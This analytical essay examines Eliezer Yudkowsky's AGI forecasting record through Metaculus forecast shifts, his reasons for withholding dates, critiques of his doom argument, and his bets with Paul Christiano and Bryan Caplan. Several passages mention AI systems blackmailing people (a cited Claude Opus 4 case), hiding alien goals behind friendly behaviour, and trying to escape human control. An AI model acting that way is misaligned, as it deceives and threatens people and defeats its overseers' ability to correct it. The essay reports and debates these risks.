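Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI has changed direction at least four times in under seven years. Shortly before Yudkowsky posted on 18 April 2022, the date was ten years later than it had been in November 2020. Leong reported that it had moved six years earlier, but this only returned it to where it had been in February 2021, so the crowd had not been moving steadily towards Yudkowsky's view.

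The Metaculus crowd may have made a different mistake from the one Yudkowsky described. In a comment on Leong's March 2023 post, the writer gwern noted that the forecast date for the first general AI system had drifted later through 2021 and then dropped "like a stone". He found this hard to explain because he saw 2021 as full of research supporting the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks keep improving as they get bigger. If he was right, the crowd spent a year moving the wrong way, and Yudkowsky could have been ahead of it even though he described its error badly.

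Another commenter there, Gabe M, fitted a straight line to the same dates and found that they had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. Extending the line gave an AGI date of 9 October 2025. Using only the forecasts made since the start of 2022, the slope was 16 years per calendar year and the AGI date was 31 October 2023. Both days passed without the question resolving, so extrapolating the crowd's recent trend would have produced badly wrong forecasts. A third commenter, dsj, thought the data fitted one steep revision in early 2022 with little trend after it.

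The swings of 2022 also support artifex's reply to Yudkowsky under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, that a five-year move in either direction within three years was likely anyway. If the forecast date moves randomly with no trend, and its yearly change has a standard deviation (a typical size) of five years, then it has about a 56% chance of being at least five years earlier than now at some point in the next three years. It has the same chance of being at least five years later, so predicting one of those moves shows little skill.

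Between August 2025 and July 2026, the community's median moved from April 2027 to August 2028. The passage of time alone may explain this later slide. In August 2025 the community gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026. Once that day had passed without a qualifying system, a rational forecaster would drop those dates and spread their probability proportionally over the rest. The new median would be the date that previously had 62.5% of the probability before it. The August 2025 forecast had a median of April 2027 and an upper quartile of June 2030, so that date was probably in 2028.

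As with any open question of this kind, the forecast date for AGI moves later with each month that AGI doesn't arrive, and the balancing jump to an earlier date comes only when it does. The date has moved more than twenty years earlier since early 2020 despite this effect, which counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour. The effect was small because the crowd had given little probability to AGI arriving in those months.

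### Why Gato moved the date

David Johnston doubted that any laboratory would want one system for both language and video games, so he had to forecast both when AI could do the tasks and when anyone would bother to demonstrate that it could.

The second, doubt about how soon anyone will combine the skills, can move a date a long way. Suppose a forecaster expects the technology to be ready in 2028 but gives an even chance that nobody will combine the skills until 2045. Her mean date is mid-2036. If a major laboratory then builds a system of roughly the right kind, and she lowers the chance of that delay to 10%, her mean date falls to late 2029. Her forecast has moved by nearly seven years, compared with eight for Johnston's own, with no change in her view of how fast AI is advancing.

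Kokotajlo's point that Gato used published components is a good criticism of anyone surprised by its abilities, but it doesn't answer Johnston's doubt, which has held up fairly well. The Metaculus question was still open in October 2026, even though its mathematics task is a college entrance exam and AI systems had reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad more than a year earlier.

Johnston was only one forecaster, and nobody knows how many others reasoned as he did. He also said that he tends to defer somewhat to the community. That is sensible for an individual, but if many forecasters do it, they slow the movement of the same median they are deferring to, and the crowd reacts to news more slowly than its members would alone.

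### A crowd is not a single forecaster

The theorem is about one person's beliefs, but the community prediction can move without anyone changing their mind, because different people are forecasting. A commenter on Leong's April 2022 post noticed that 60 forecasters had joined the question in a few days, increasing their number by about 20%, and suspected that the sudden attention had caused the drop.

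Even artifex, who was defending the forecasters, agreed that the median moves predictably, which a good Bayesian would avoid. Artifex blamed a lack of time, since nearly all the forecasters are unpaid and there are thousands of questions to update. The community's answers to related questions could also conflict. In March 2023 its dates for weakly general AI and the first general system were about eight years apart, but a commenter under Leong's post pointed out that it also expected superintelligence only 42.6 months after weak AGI. Artifex thought that anyone can find such faults, and that finding them doesn't make a person better at forecasting AGI.

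Yudkowsky wondered in April 2022 whether Metaculus' forecast of its own future forecast would be saner. Metaculus already had such a question. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what date for AGI the site's best forecasters would give two years later. It opened in July 2020 and closed eight days after Yudkowsky's post. The 81 participants' median forecast was May 2035, with the middle half of the probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The actual answer was June 2030.

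A well-calibrated crowd would miss by that much on the early side a little under a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias, though the miss is in the direction Yudkowsky would have expected. The timing is more revealing, because the date on the main question had reached 2033 a week before this one closed, while the participants were still at 2035. Many of them had probably entered a forecast months earlier and never updated it.

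So Yudkowsky had a point that the crowd was slow to update, and this was at least partly due to inattention. His stronger suggestion, that the direction of its updates had been obvious for years, doesn't fit the fact that the crowd's predicted date moved later by ten years between November 2020 and early April 2022.

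## Why does Yudkowsky avoid giving dates and probabilities?

In December 2021, about four months before his first post mocking Metaculus, Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), which includes several reasons for not sharing his own dates for AGI. He imagines conversations with people who have tried to predict the year of AGI, from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in 2020. Most of the essay criticises one forecasting method, which starts from the computing power of the brain.

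### Foreseeing an invention without dating it

Yudkowsky's main reason is that people can sometimes foresee an invention but can almost never say when it will come. Some people correctly expected nuclear weapons and powered flight, he writes, but they did not predict the years, 1945 and 1903. Two years beforehand, some still said the invention was fifty years away, while others had called it imminent decades too early. He advises people without inside knowledge to plan on at most two years' warning of AGI.

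He says that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- the computing power available, which grows steadily enough to plot;
- knowledge of how to build minds, which also grows but is very hard to measure;
- the computing power that AGI would need at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

AGI becomes possible in the first year when the available computing power reaches the amount AGI requires, given what people know by then. Available power rises over time and the required amount falls as people learn more, so the two should eventually meet, but a forecaster who can plot only the available power can't say when. Yudkowsky's joke version is a law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

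Ignorance of this kind widens a forecast but doesn't make one impossible. Suppose available computing power doubles every two years and the amount required halves every two years, so that the ratio of required to available power halves every year. If a forecaster's estimate of today's requirement could be wrong by a factor of a million, which is about twenty doublings, her date could be wrong by about twenty years.

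Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, was more hopeful about forecasting. He commented on Yudkowsky's essay that forecasts based on computing power, research labour and time do relatively well for technology forecasts. He would give computing power the most attention, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Another commenter, adamShimi, read Yudkowsky as arguing that the best available basis for a forecast may still be no good.

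Yudkowsky's historical examples are also less clear than he suggests. His imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI around 2010. Christiano thought this uncharitable, and read the real Moravec as predicting major effects from AI between 2010 and 2030. Kokotajlo looked through Moravec's book *Mind Children* and found that Moravec seems to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038. Neither period had ended in October 2026.

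In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky calls this a more serious and sensible way of phrasing an estimate than a single date. A range like Vinge's would have met much of Jotto999's demand.

Yudkowsky disputes the argument that his uncertainty should push his dates later, towards everyone else's. He points out that a seemingly humble median of 50,000 years from now implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which most people would call overconfident. He is right that no probability distribution is neutral. But he admits in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he must have an implicit distribution himself, and that never having tried to work out a median year is no defence. He even advises people who can't find a sharper model to put a numerical distribution on their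 ignorance.

### The harm a number might do

Yudkowsky calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He fears that if he turned his intuitions into stated probabilities and relied on them, the probabilities would be worse than the intuitions. One danger is that a number keeps influencing people's thinking after the reason for it is gone. In the essay, a character called Humbali learns that his old estimate was based on the wrong thing, but he adopts a new figure with no better basis and merely widens the range around it.

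This is a real danger for someone who then bases their plans on the number. But Yudkowsky could publish a forecast for others to check and still act on his intuitions.

People can also get better at putting intuitions into numbers. Random House's page for *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, lists keeping score and admitting error among the habits of good forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the book, found that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188, a modest gain. The questions were about world politics, and according to notes on the book at Open Source Ecology, this skill reaches three months to a year and a half ahead. Practice might therefore help Yudkowsky predict next year's AI results, but nobody knows whether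 it would help him predict AGI.

His early forecasts are another argument for giving numbers. In 1999, at nineteen, he wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He now credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", instead of hiding behind a wide, dignified distribution. Vague remarks make errors even harder to see than wide distributions do, because they are never scored.

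Yudkowsky also wrote that AGI timelines are bad for mental health, and worried that other people might be even less able to bear them than he is. He has not been gentle about the conclusion, though. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a profile from 2025 or 2026 (it gives his age as 46), opens with the reporter recalling that Yudkowsky told him at their first meeting there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested, evasive messages and might respond to a clear, unambivalent one.

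Some people may find a countdown harder to live with than an undated threat, and if so, the two positions are compatible. But Yudkowsky gave the Guardian a rough countdown in early 2024, so by then this reason no longer kept him from doing so.

He also doesn't want to help AI developers. The 2021 essay mentions mixture-of-experts, a technique that trains a neural network in smaller pieces and combines them, as an example of an advance that could make AI cheaper to build. Yudkowsky adds that if he thought it was promising he wouldn't call attention to it, because he doesn't want to shorten timelines to win an argument on the internet. This is a good reason to withhold technical forecasts, and he may have kept some of his best ones private. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a date, because an engineer couldn't use a date to build anything. He could even record a technical forecast safely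 by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would keep the forecast secret but let him prove later what he had written.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares begin *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by distinguishing easy calls from hard calls. An easy call is a prediction that comes true however events unfold, with few exceptions, while a hard call depends on how they unfold. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, but nobody can predict where each molecule will be ten minutes later. Yudkowsky and Soares consider humanity's extinction by superhuman AI an easy call and its date a hard one.

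They apply this to timing in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online supplement. Leo Szilard was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, but when he wrote to warn the United States in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They write that dangerous AI might take another ten years or a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and that people have to be able to act without knowing which.

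This is reasonable as an argument about policy. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the reviewer lincolnquirk doubts some of the book's easy calls but agrees that nobody should build superintelligence, whether the chance of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%. A reader can accept that conclusion without a date or a precise probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to having to know what day AI will arrive, but this is a poor answer to Jotto999, because a Metaculus forecaster doesn't have to know the day either. The roll of a die is also a hard call, but anyone can state the probability of each result.

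They also point to Metaculus, where the forecast date for the first general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Their figures end in 2023, and the date changed little from then until mid-2026.

The supplement is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2022 posts. In it, he and Soares claim no special knowledge of timing, but in April 2022 he wrote as someone six years ahead of other people. He could reply that he can tell a forecast is too late without knowing the exact date. He did say in the 2021 essay that, on his own model, Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long. But to say that, he needs at least a rough curve of his own.

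Whether extinction is an easy call is also disputed. Although AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents loss of control over superhuman AI as the book's one easy call, lincolnquirk searched the text for the phrase and listed twelve examples, including a losing lottery ticket and the claim that a superintelligence will not dutifully serve its creators. The reviewer agreed that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and could defeat humanity, but was less persuaded that they would decide to, or that they would not serve their makers.

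It is easy to predict that a lottery ticket will lose or an ice cube will melt, because people have seen many of them and understand the odds or the physics. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the claim that nearly every path leads to extinction has to rest on theory. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972. Someone who is good at recognising easy calls should still be right nearly every time, and others could check this if that person labelled enough of them in advance.

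### Defences offered by other people

In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, adamShimi suggested another reason for Yudkowsky's silence, which is that some beliefs support qualitative conclusions but don't yield an honest probability curve. For example, Yudkowsky's model of rising computing power and falling requirements could convince someone that AGI is coming and still leave them with no idea how to draw the curve.

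Beliefs like these can still be tested if they rule something out. For example, someone can predict which of two events will happen first without giving a probability distribution over dates. In the same comments, Christiano argued with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, about whether small teams could still lead in AI. Christiano eventually said the discussion was unproductive unless people would "actually predict something about the world". Habryka thought this was fair and said he would try to come up with something testable.

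The other commenter, lc, argued that a safety advocate who names dates loses whether he is right or wrong. If he is right, the disaster has happened, and if he is wrong, people who want to ignore the risk will hold the mistake against him.

Press coverage partly supports lc's view. In early 2024 Yudkowsky told the Guardian that, if forced to put probabilities on things, he had a sense that "our current remaining timeline looks more like five years than 50 years", and that it could be two years or ten. HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) printed the quotation under a headline that left out the hesitation and the range. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) misreported his old guess that planet-destroying nanotechnology would exist by 2010 as a claim that it would destroy humanity by then. The reviewer added that a serial doom-monger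 can still be right.

But Yudkowsky has also drawn criticism for not giving dates. In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, Pessimists Archive compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist known for his failed predictions of disaster from overpopulation, and asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong. The writer shows no more respect for him than for Ehrlich, who did give dates. If lc is right, a safety advocate should avoid comparisons with other forecasters altogether, which Yudkowsky did not do when he mocked Metaculus.

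### The numbers he has given anyway

Yudkowsky has named dates or probabilities on several occasions:

| When | What he said | Could anyone score it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Self-improving AI surpasses humanity in 2020; war with nanotechnology before 2015 | Both dates have passed, but he gave no probabilities | *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* |
| December 2021 | His behaviour suggests a median for AGI "well before 2050" | Only as a limit on the median | *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* |
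| December 2021 | If AI built by methods as inefficient as today's ends the world, it will probably do so before "say 2040(???)" | Barely, because it is conditional and he marked the year as a guess | *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* |
| Early 2024 | The time left looks more like five years than fifty; it could be two or ten | Roughly | HOLO |
| 2025, with Soares | Perhaps another ten years, or a breakthrough tomorrow | No | If Anyone Builds It |
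| Reported in 2025 or 2026 | A 99.5% chance that AI will kill the reporter | Not within any stated period | DT Next |

The Guardian answer is the most informative. Counted from February 2024, five years ends in February 2029 and ten years in February 2034. The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was about 2033 in the nearest reading before the interview and July 2032 in the nearest one after it. Yudkowsky therefore seemed to expect the end of the world a few years before the crowd expected the technology. By October 2026 the crowd's median had moved about two years towards him, to November 2030. If the world hasn't ended by February 2034, it would be fair to count his answer as a miss, although he never said how likely he thought a longer wait was.

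The 99.5% figure also implies a short timeline, because AI can only kill the reporter if he doesn't die of something else first. If he was fifty, he had roughly a 2% chance of dying of ordinary causes within five years, so a 99.5% chance of death by AI makes sense only if it comes within about a year. Yudkowsky surely just meant that he was almost certain, but the example does support his complaint that the probabilities he states are less sensible than the intuitions behind them.

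### Can anyone test his central claim in time?

Yudkowsky's main claim is about what a superintelligence would do once somebody built it, so a date would not be enough to test it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that he and Soares have made this claim impossible to test before one is built. Barnett is the forecaster who helped to clarify the Metaculus question on AGI. He and his co-authors founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute.

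Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training methods give an AI alien preferences, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues think a theory about training should also predict something about the systems people already use, and that this theory only explains those systems' behaviour afterwards. They don't demand a demonstration with a real superintelligence.

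Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's good behaviour reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, which they consider implausible without specific evidence. When Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour, such as blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Barnett and colleagues answer that it looks human rather than alien.

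There is some tension in their argument. They write that people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, and that the theory would most naturally predict such plots. If it does predict them, it can be tested and, by their account, has done badly so far; if it doesn't, the good behaviour of today's systems is no evidence against it. They have a stronger case when they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with both.

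Defenders reply that the argument never depended on how weak systems behave. Yudkowsky and Soares say that today's AIs already pursue alien aims that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful, and that these AIs are too weak to do great harm. On this view, engineers can test their methods only before an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with humanity, but the methods have to work on the first try once it is.

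Barnett and colleagues doubt that the divide will be so sharp. They expect a long period in which AIs resemble Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and in which engineers find and fix faults. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which would turn on their owners when fully grown, however slowly they grew. If that is right, the intermediate period may give little warning. But if misaligned AIs are less patient or worse at hiding their aims, engineers should catch some of them trying to escape control, and both sides could state now how likely they think that is.

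Defenders also point out that if the two theories agree about every system weaker than a superintelligence, the claim that gradual fixes will keep working is just as hard to test in advance as Yudkowsky's. His side did make predictions that differed from those of other opponents, such as people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes or would remain a passive tool.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats safety as the default, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. If two theories give the same probability to everything observed so far, those observations don't change the odds between them. A probability of 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1, which would have to come entirely from theoretical argument. Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman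 system exists. If a reader gave Yudkowsky's answer to each question an 80% chance of being right, and treated the three as independent, the chance that he is right about all of them would be about 51%.

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky asks more of other forecasters than he usually offers himself. He told Open Philanthropy that a model solid enough to produce a median year should also produce bold predictions about the nearer future. He also wrote that people whose models conflict should look for an accessible test whose result they would predict differently. The same standards should apply to his own model, which makes him almost certain of extinction.

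## Which bets has he made, and how much do they show?

Yudkowsky has made at least nine bets since 2008, most for small sums, on subjects ranging from particle physics to UFOs. Only one set his view of AI progress against a probability stated by another AI researcher, Christiano. That bet was on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

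### Why he and Christiano found so little to bet on

The two men spent many hours in late 2021 looking for events they would predict differently. Although they disagree about how suddenly AI will transform the world, they predict much the same things for the near future.

They also cared about different questions. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Open Philanthropy forecast that Yudkowsky later attacked, Christiano said that Yudkowsky seemed to be overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked whether neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Someone who trusts such graphs can easily turn them into bets by extending the line.

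Yudkowsky's side was more interested in what kinds of algorithm are possible. In a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger imagined an algorithm, unlike current ones, that could do science at a human level without a huge amount of computing power. He said that whether one exists is "just a fact about the physical world", and that he was confused about why it mattered that most innovations have had little impact. He may be right, but nobody can settle a bet on whether such an algorithm exists until someone finds one.

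Yudkowsky also tried working from Christiano's picture of the future. In a comment under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he recalled naming three events that he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- programmers of ordinary professional skill earning $10 million a year;
- the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends;
- somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

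Christiano did not expect many $10 million programmers either, and thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, in which case he couldn't collect. Christiano suggested paying him once the end seemed too close for four years of fast growth to happen first, but admitted that this was unsatisfying. Christiano had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he might make a really surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

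One hazard of public betting is adverse selection. If Yudkowsky looks through twenty of Christiano's opinions and challenges the one that seems most wrong to him, that opinion is more likely than the others to be a mistake, even if Christiano is the better forecaster overall. Christiano later gave this as one reason for his poor first estimate on the Olympiad.

Another hazard is that losing a bet can hurt a forecaster's reputation more than winning helps it. Someone who gives an event an 8% chance will usually be right, but gets little credit because most people didn't expect the event anyway. If it does happen, people tend to remember that the forecaster thought it unlikely. Christiano was uneasy about being on this side of the Olympiad bet. He thought most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky or go higher, though he guessed that most AI academics would favor his own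 estimate over Yudkowsky's. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view and his own probability to be nearer 50%.

### The terms of the Olympiad bet

At first Christiano thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of reach. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds in November 2021, he settled on 8%. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", and that he would have to look into it before saying how much more. When Christiano published the terms in February 2022, he invited Yudkowsky to revise his figure, and pointed out that with a higher one Yudkowsky would gain more credit if he was right and lose more if he was wrong. Christiano also emailed him, and then took the figure to be exactly 16%.

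No money was at stake. The winner would get what Christiano called epistemic credit, measured by the difference between their log scores:

| Outcome | Christiano's log score (8%) | Yudkowsky's log score (16%) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | −3.64 bits | −2.64 bits | Yudkowsky, by 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | −0.12 bits | −0.25 bits | Christiano, by 0.13 bits |

A bronze or silver medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, since Christiano thought those much more likely.

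They based the bet on the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. It required developers to make their AI open-source before the Olympiad began, which Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". He stood by his number for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question about the bet on the play-money betting site Manifold, Christiano explained how he would judge the result:

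- The developers had to build the system and choose its settings before 15 July 2025, and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's three problems, like the human contestants.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer can check, but only complete solutions counted.
- It could draft many proofs of a problem but had to submit one.

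Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. He noticed that Yudkowsky had said "by end of 2025", while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the Olympiad. He would have said 10% if developers had been allowed to keep trying the 2025 problems until December.

### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Manifold's traders had put the chance of an AI reaching gold at 45% shortly before.

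Google DeepMind's result met Christiano's terms most clearly, because its model worked within the official time limit and the Olympiad's own markers graded it. OpenAI said its model had kept to the same time limit without tools or internet access, and that three former medallists had agreed on its marks. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance. His caution is reasonable for OpenAI's claim, but the bet needed only one gold medal. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and the Manifold question resolved to yes.

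Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and none did. By his definition, the hardest problem was usually number 6. In 2025 it was a combinatorics problem that neither system solved. An AI came closer in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6. But his definition switched to problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year, and the systems failed on problem 3. They also took far longer than the contest allows. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem, so the result gives Christiano no advantage over him.

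One commenter warned in 2022 that 8% and 4% were too close together. He had won a silver medal and served on the jury of a similar competition, and he argued that a program could win gold by grinding through many of the easier problems, without being able to solve the hardest. The 2025 result fits his argument well.

### Did the gold medal show much about AI?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the choice of problems made the medal uninformative. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems between 5 and 25 (easy to medium) and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

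AI systems could already solve problems at least as hard as those five. In May, Google had reported that a version of Gemini solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. Its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch AI saw real progress only in reliability, because the new models could submit just one answer to each problem and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

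This is a good argument about what the models learned to do between May and July 2025, but the bet covered four years. If AI could already solve such problems in May 2025, progress since 2021 had been fast enough for gold even before an AI won it. An easy set of problems doesn't excuse Christiano's 8% either. He wrote in 2022 that one of the four Olympiads would probably be quite easy, and that this accounted for most of the chance of gold. But he had mainly worried about a specialised theorem prover getting lucky, and general language models won gold instead.

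Christiano played down the bet in 2025, before he knew the result. He said he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how difficult tasks in his own field are for a machine. He had also moved most of the way to 8% within a week, without seeing any new AI results, so he thought his original error had little to do with forecasting AI. But he added that public progress in AI mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. This is more relevant to the bet than his original error, because it concerns the 8% estimate and not the one he had already abandoned.

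In 2022 he had expected to learn more from a gold medal. He wrote that it might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Both changes would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. He also wrote that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and that the subject had little economic importance. The bet was therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth in the crowded, profitable fields where he most expects it to be.

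### What one bit is worth

The gold medal is evidence of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, because he gave it twice the probability Christiano did. If there had been no gold medal, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two men equally likely to be the better AI forecaster, and who considered the bet a fair test of that, would now give Yudkowsky a two-thirds chance of being the better one.

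Christiano originally proposed that observers reweight their trust in the two men by these ratios. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested giving Yudkowsky 1.05 times the weight instead of twice. Christiano moved the proposal to a footnote and agreed it would be reasonable not to update much. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people really want to know whose general model of AI is better.

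Yudkowsky also did better than Christiano, but he did not do well. Both men thought gold unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 1.64 bits better than Yudkowsky's. If he privately believed the chance was much higher than 16%, he gave up most of the credit by not saying so.

### How many forecasts does a record need?

Suppose that he and Christiano gave 16% and 8% on many separate questions like this one, and that 16% was the true rate. Yudkowsky would gain one bit on 16% of the questions and lose 0.131 bits on the other 84%, so his average gain would be

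0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits per question

Moving someone from even odds to about 95% confidence takes evidence of 20 to 1, or log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Yudkowsky would need about 87 questions to gain that much on average. Even then, there would be about a one in six chance that bad luck had left him behind Christiano.

The number depends heavily on how far apart the two forecasts are:

| Better forecaster, who is right about the rate | Rival | Average gain per question | Questions for 20-to-1 evidence |
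|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 0.050 bits | 87 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.029 bits | 149 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.132 bits | 33 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.483 bits | 9 |

This is a good reason to want a bet nearer to 50%, as Christiano did. If Yudkowsky predicts the direction of AI much better than other people, a dozen questions on which they disagree widely could show it, but even a hundred might not be enough to show a slight advantage.

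The questions also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange in AI. If one new training method leads to records in mathematics, programming and science, a forecaster who expected fast progress will be right three times for much the same reason. Together, the three successes provide less than three bits of evidence, even if each would provide one bit alone.

### The bet on the end of the world

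In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, paid him $100. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 1 January 2030. Caplan wins automatically if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

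Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that bets on doomsday work if the optimist pays in advance. The pessimist then has extra money to spend before the end, and the optimist gets it back with a profit if the end doesn't come.

Doubling $100 over thirteen years requires a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan therefore saw the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

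Sumner's question shows why the bet is such weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. Suppose he was certain that the world would end in 2029 and wanted another $100 to spend first. If he had savings earning 2% above inflation, spending those would cost him less than taking Caplan's $100 if the world survived. Caplan's terms make financial sense only for someone who can't get money at less than 5.5%, and such a person should accept them even if he thinks doom is impossible.

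Caplan's side is no more revealing. His $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030 in safe investments earning 2% a year, so $200 is a good deal unless the chance that Yudkowsky won't pay is more than one in three. Another commenter thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle.

Yudkowsky presented the bet as a way to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability" to save the world, rather than as a forecast. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he admitted that survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

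Caplan's unbeaten record also shows why won bets are a poor measure of forecasting skill. One commenter said Caplan's talent lay in finding people willing to make bad bets. Another pointed out that he could bet ten Austrian-school economists, some of whom expect runaway inflation, that there would be none before 2030. He would win all ten bets and learn nothing about his own judgement. Metaculus's Peer score partly avoids this problem because forecasters there can't choose their opponents.

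### His other wagers

LessWrong users keep a public list of their bets. *Bets Registry*, by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues, includes four of Yudkowsky's. Together with the two lost in 2016 and one from 2023, they make up the rest of his known wagers:

| Subject | Terms | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built without attention to safety | He received $10 in 2008 and owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligence this way and the world survives | Open | gwern and colleagues |
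| The Higgs boson | $25 that the 2014 *Review of Particle Physics* would contain no conclusive evidence for it | Lost | gwern and colleagues |
| The Hugo Award for Best Novel | His $5 against $100 that his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* would win between 2013 and 2017 | Lost | gwern and colleagues |
| The world in 2112 | $100 in 2012 against $200 in real terms in 2112, on whether human life will still be much as it is now | Open | gwern and colleagues |
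| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | Several thousand dollars that AlphaGo would not win the match | Lost | Caplan |
| The American presidential election, 2016 | Several thousand dollars that Donald Trump would not win | Lost | Caplan |
| UFOs, 2023 | His $150,000 against $1,000 that they have ordinary explanations | Open until 2028 | LessWrong comments |

Counting the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky has won one of his five settled bets. This record is weak evidence about his calibration, though it looks terrible, because he could have been right to make a bet he expected to lose. In the Hugo bet, for instance, he risked $5 to win $100, which was worth doing if he thought his novel had more than a 4.8% chance.

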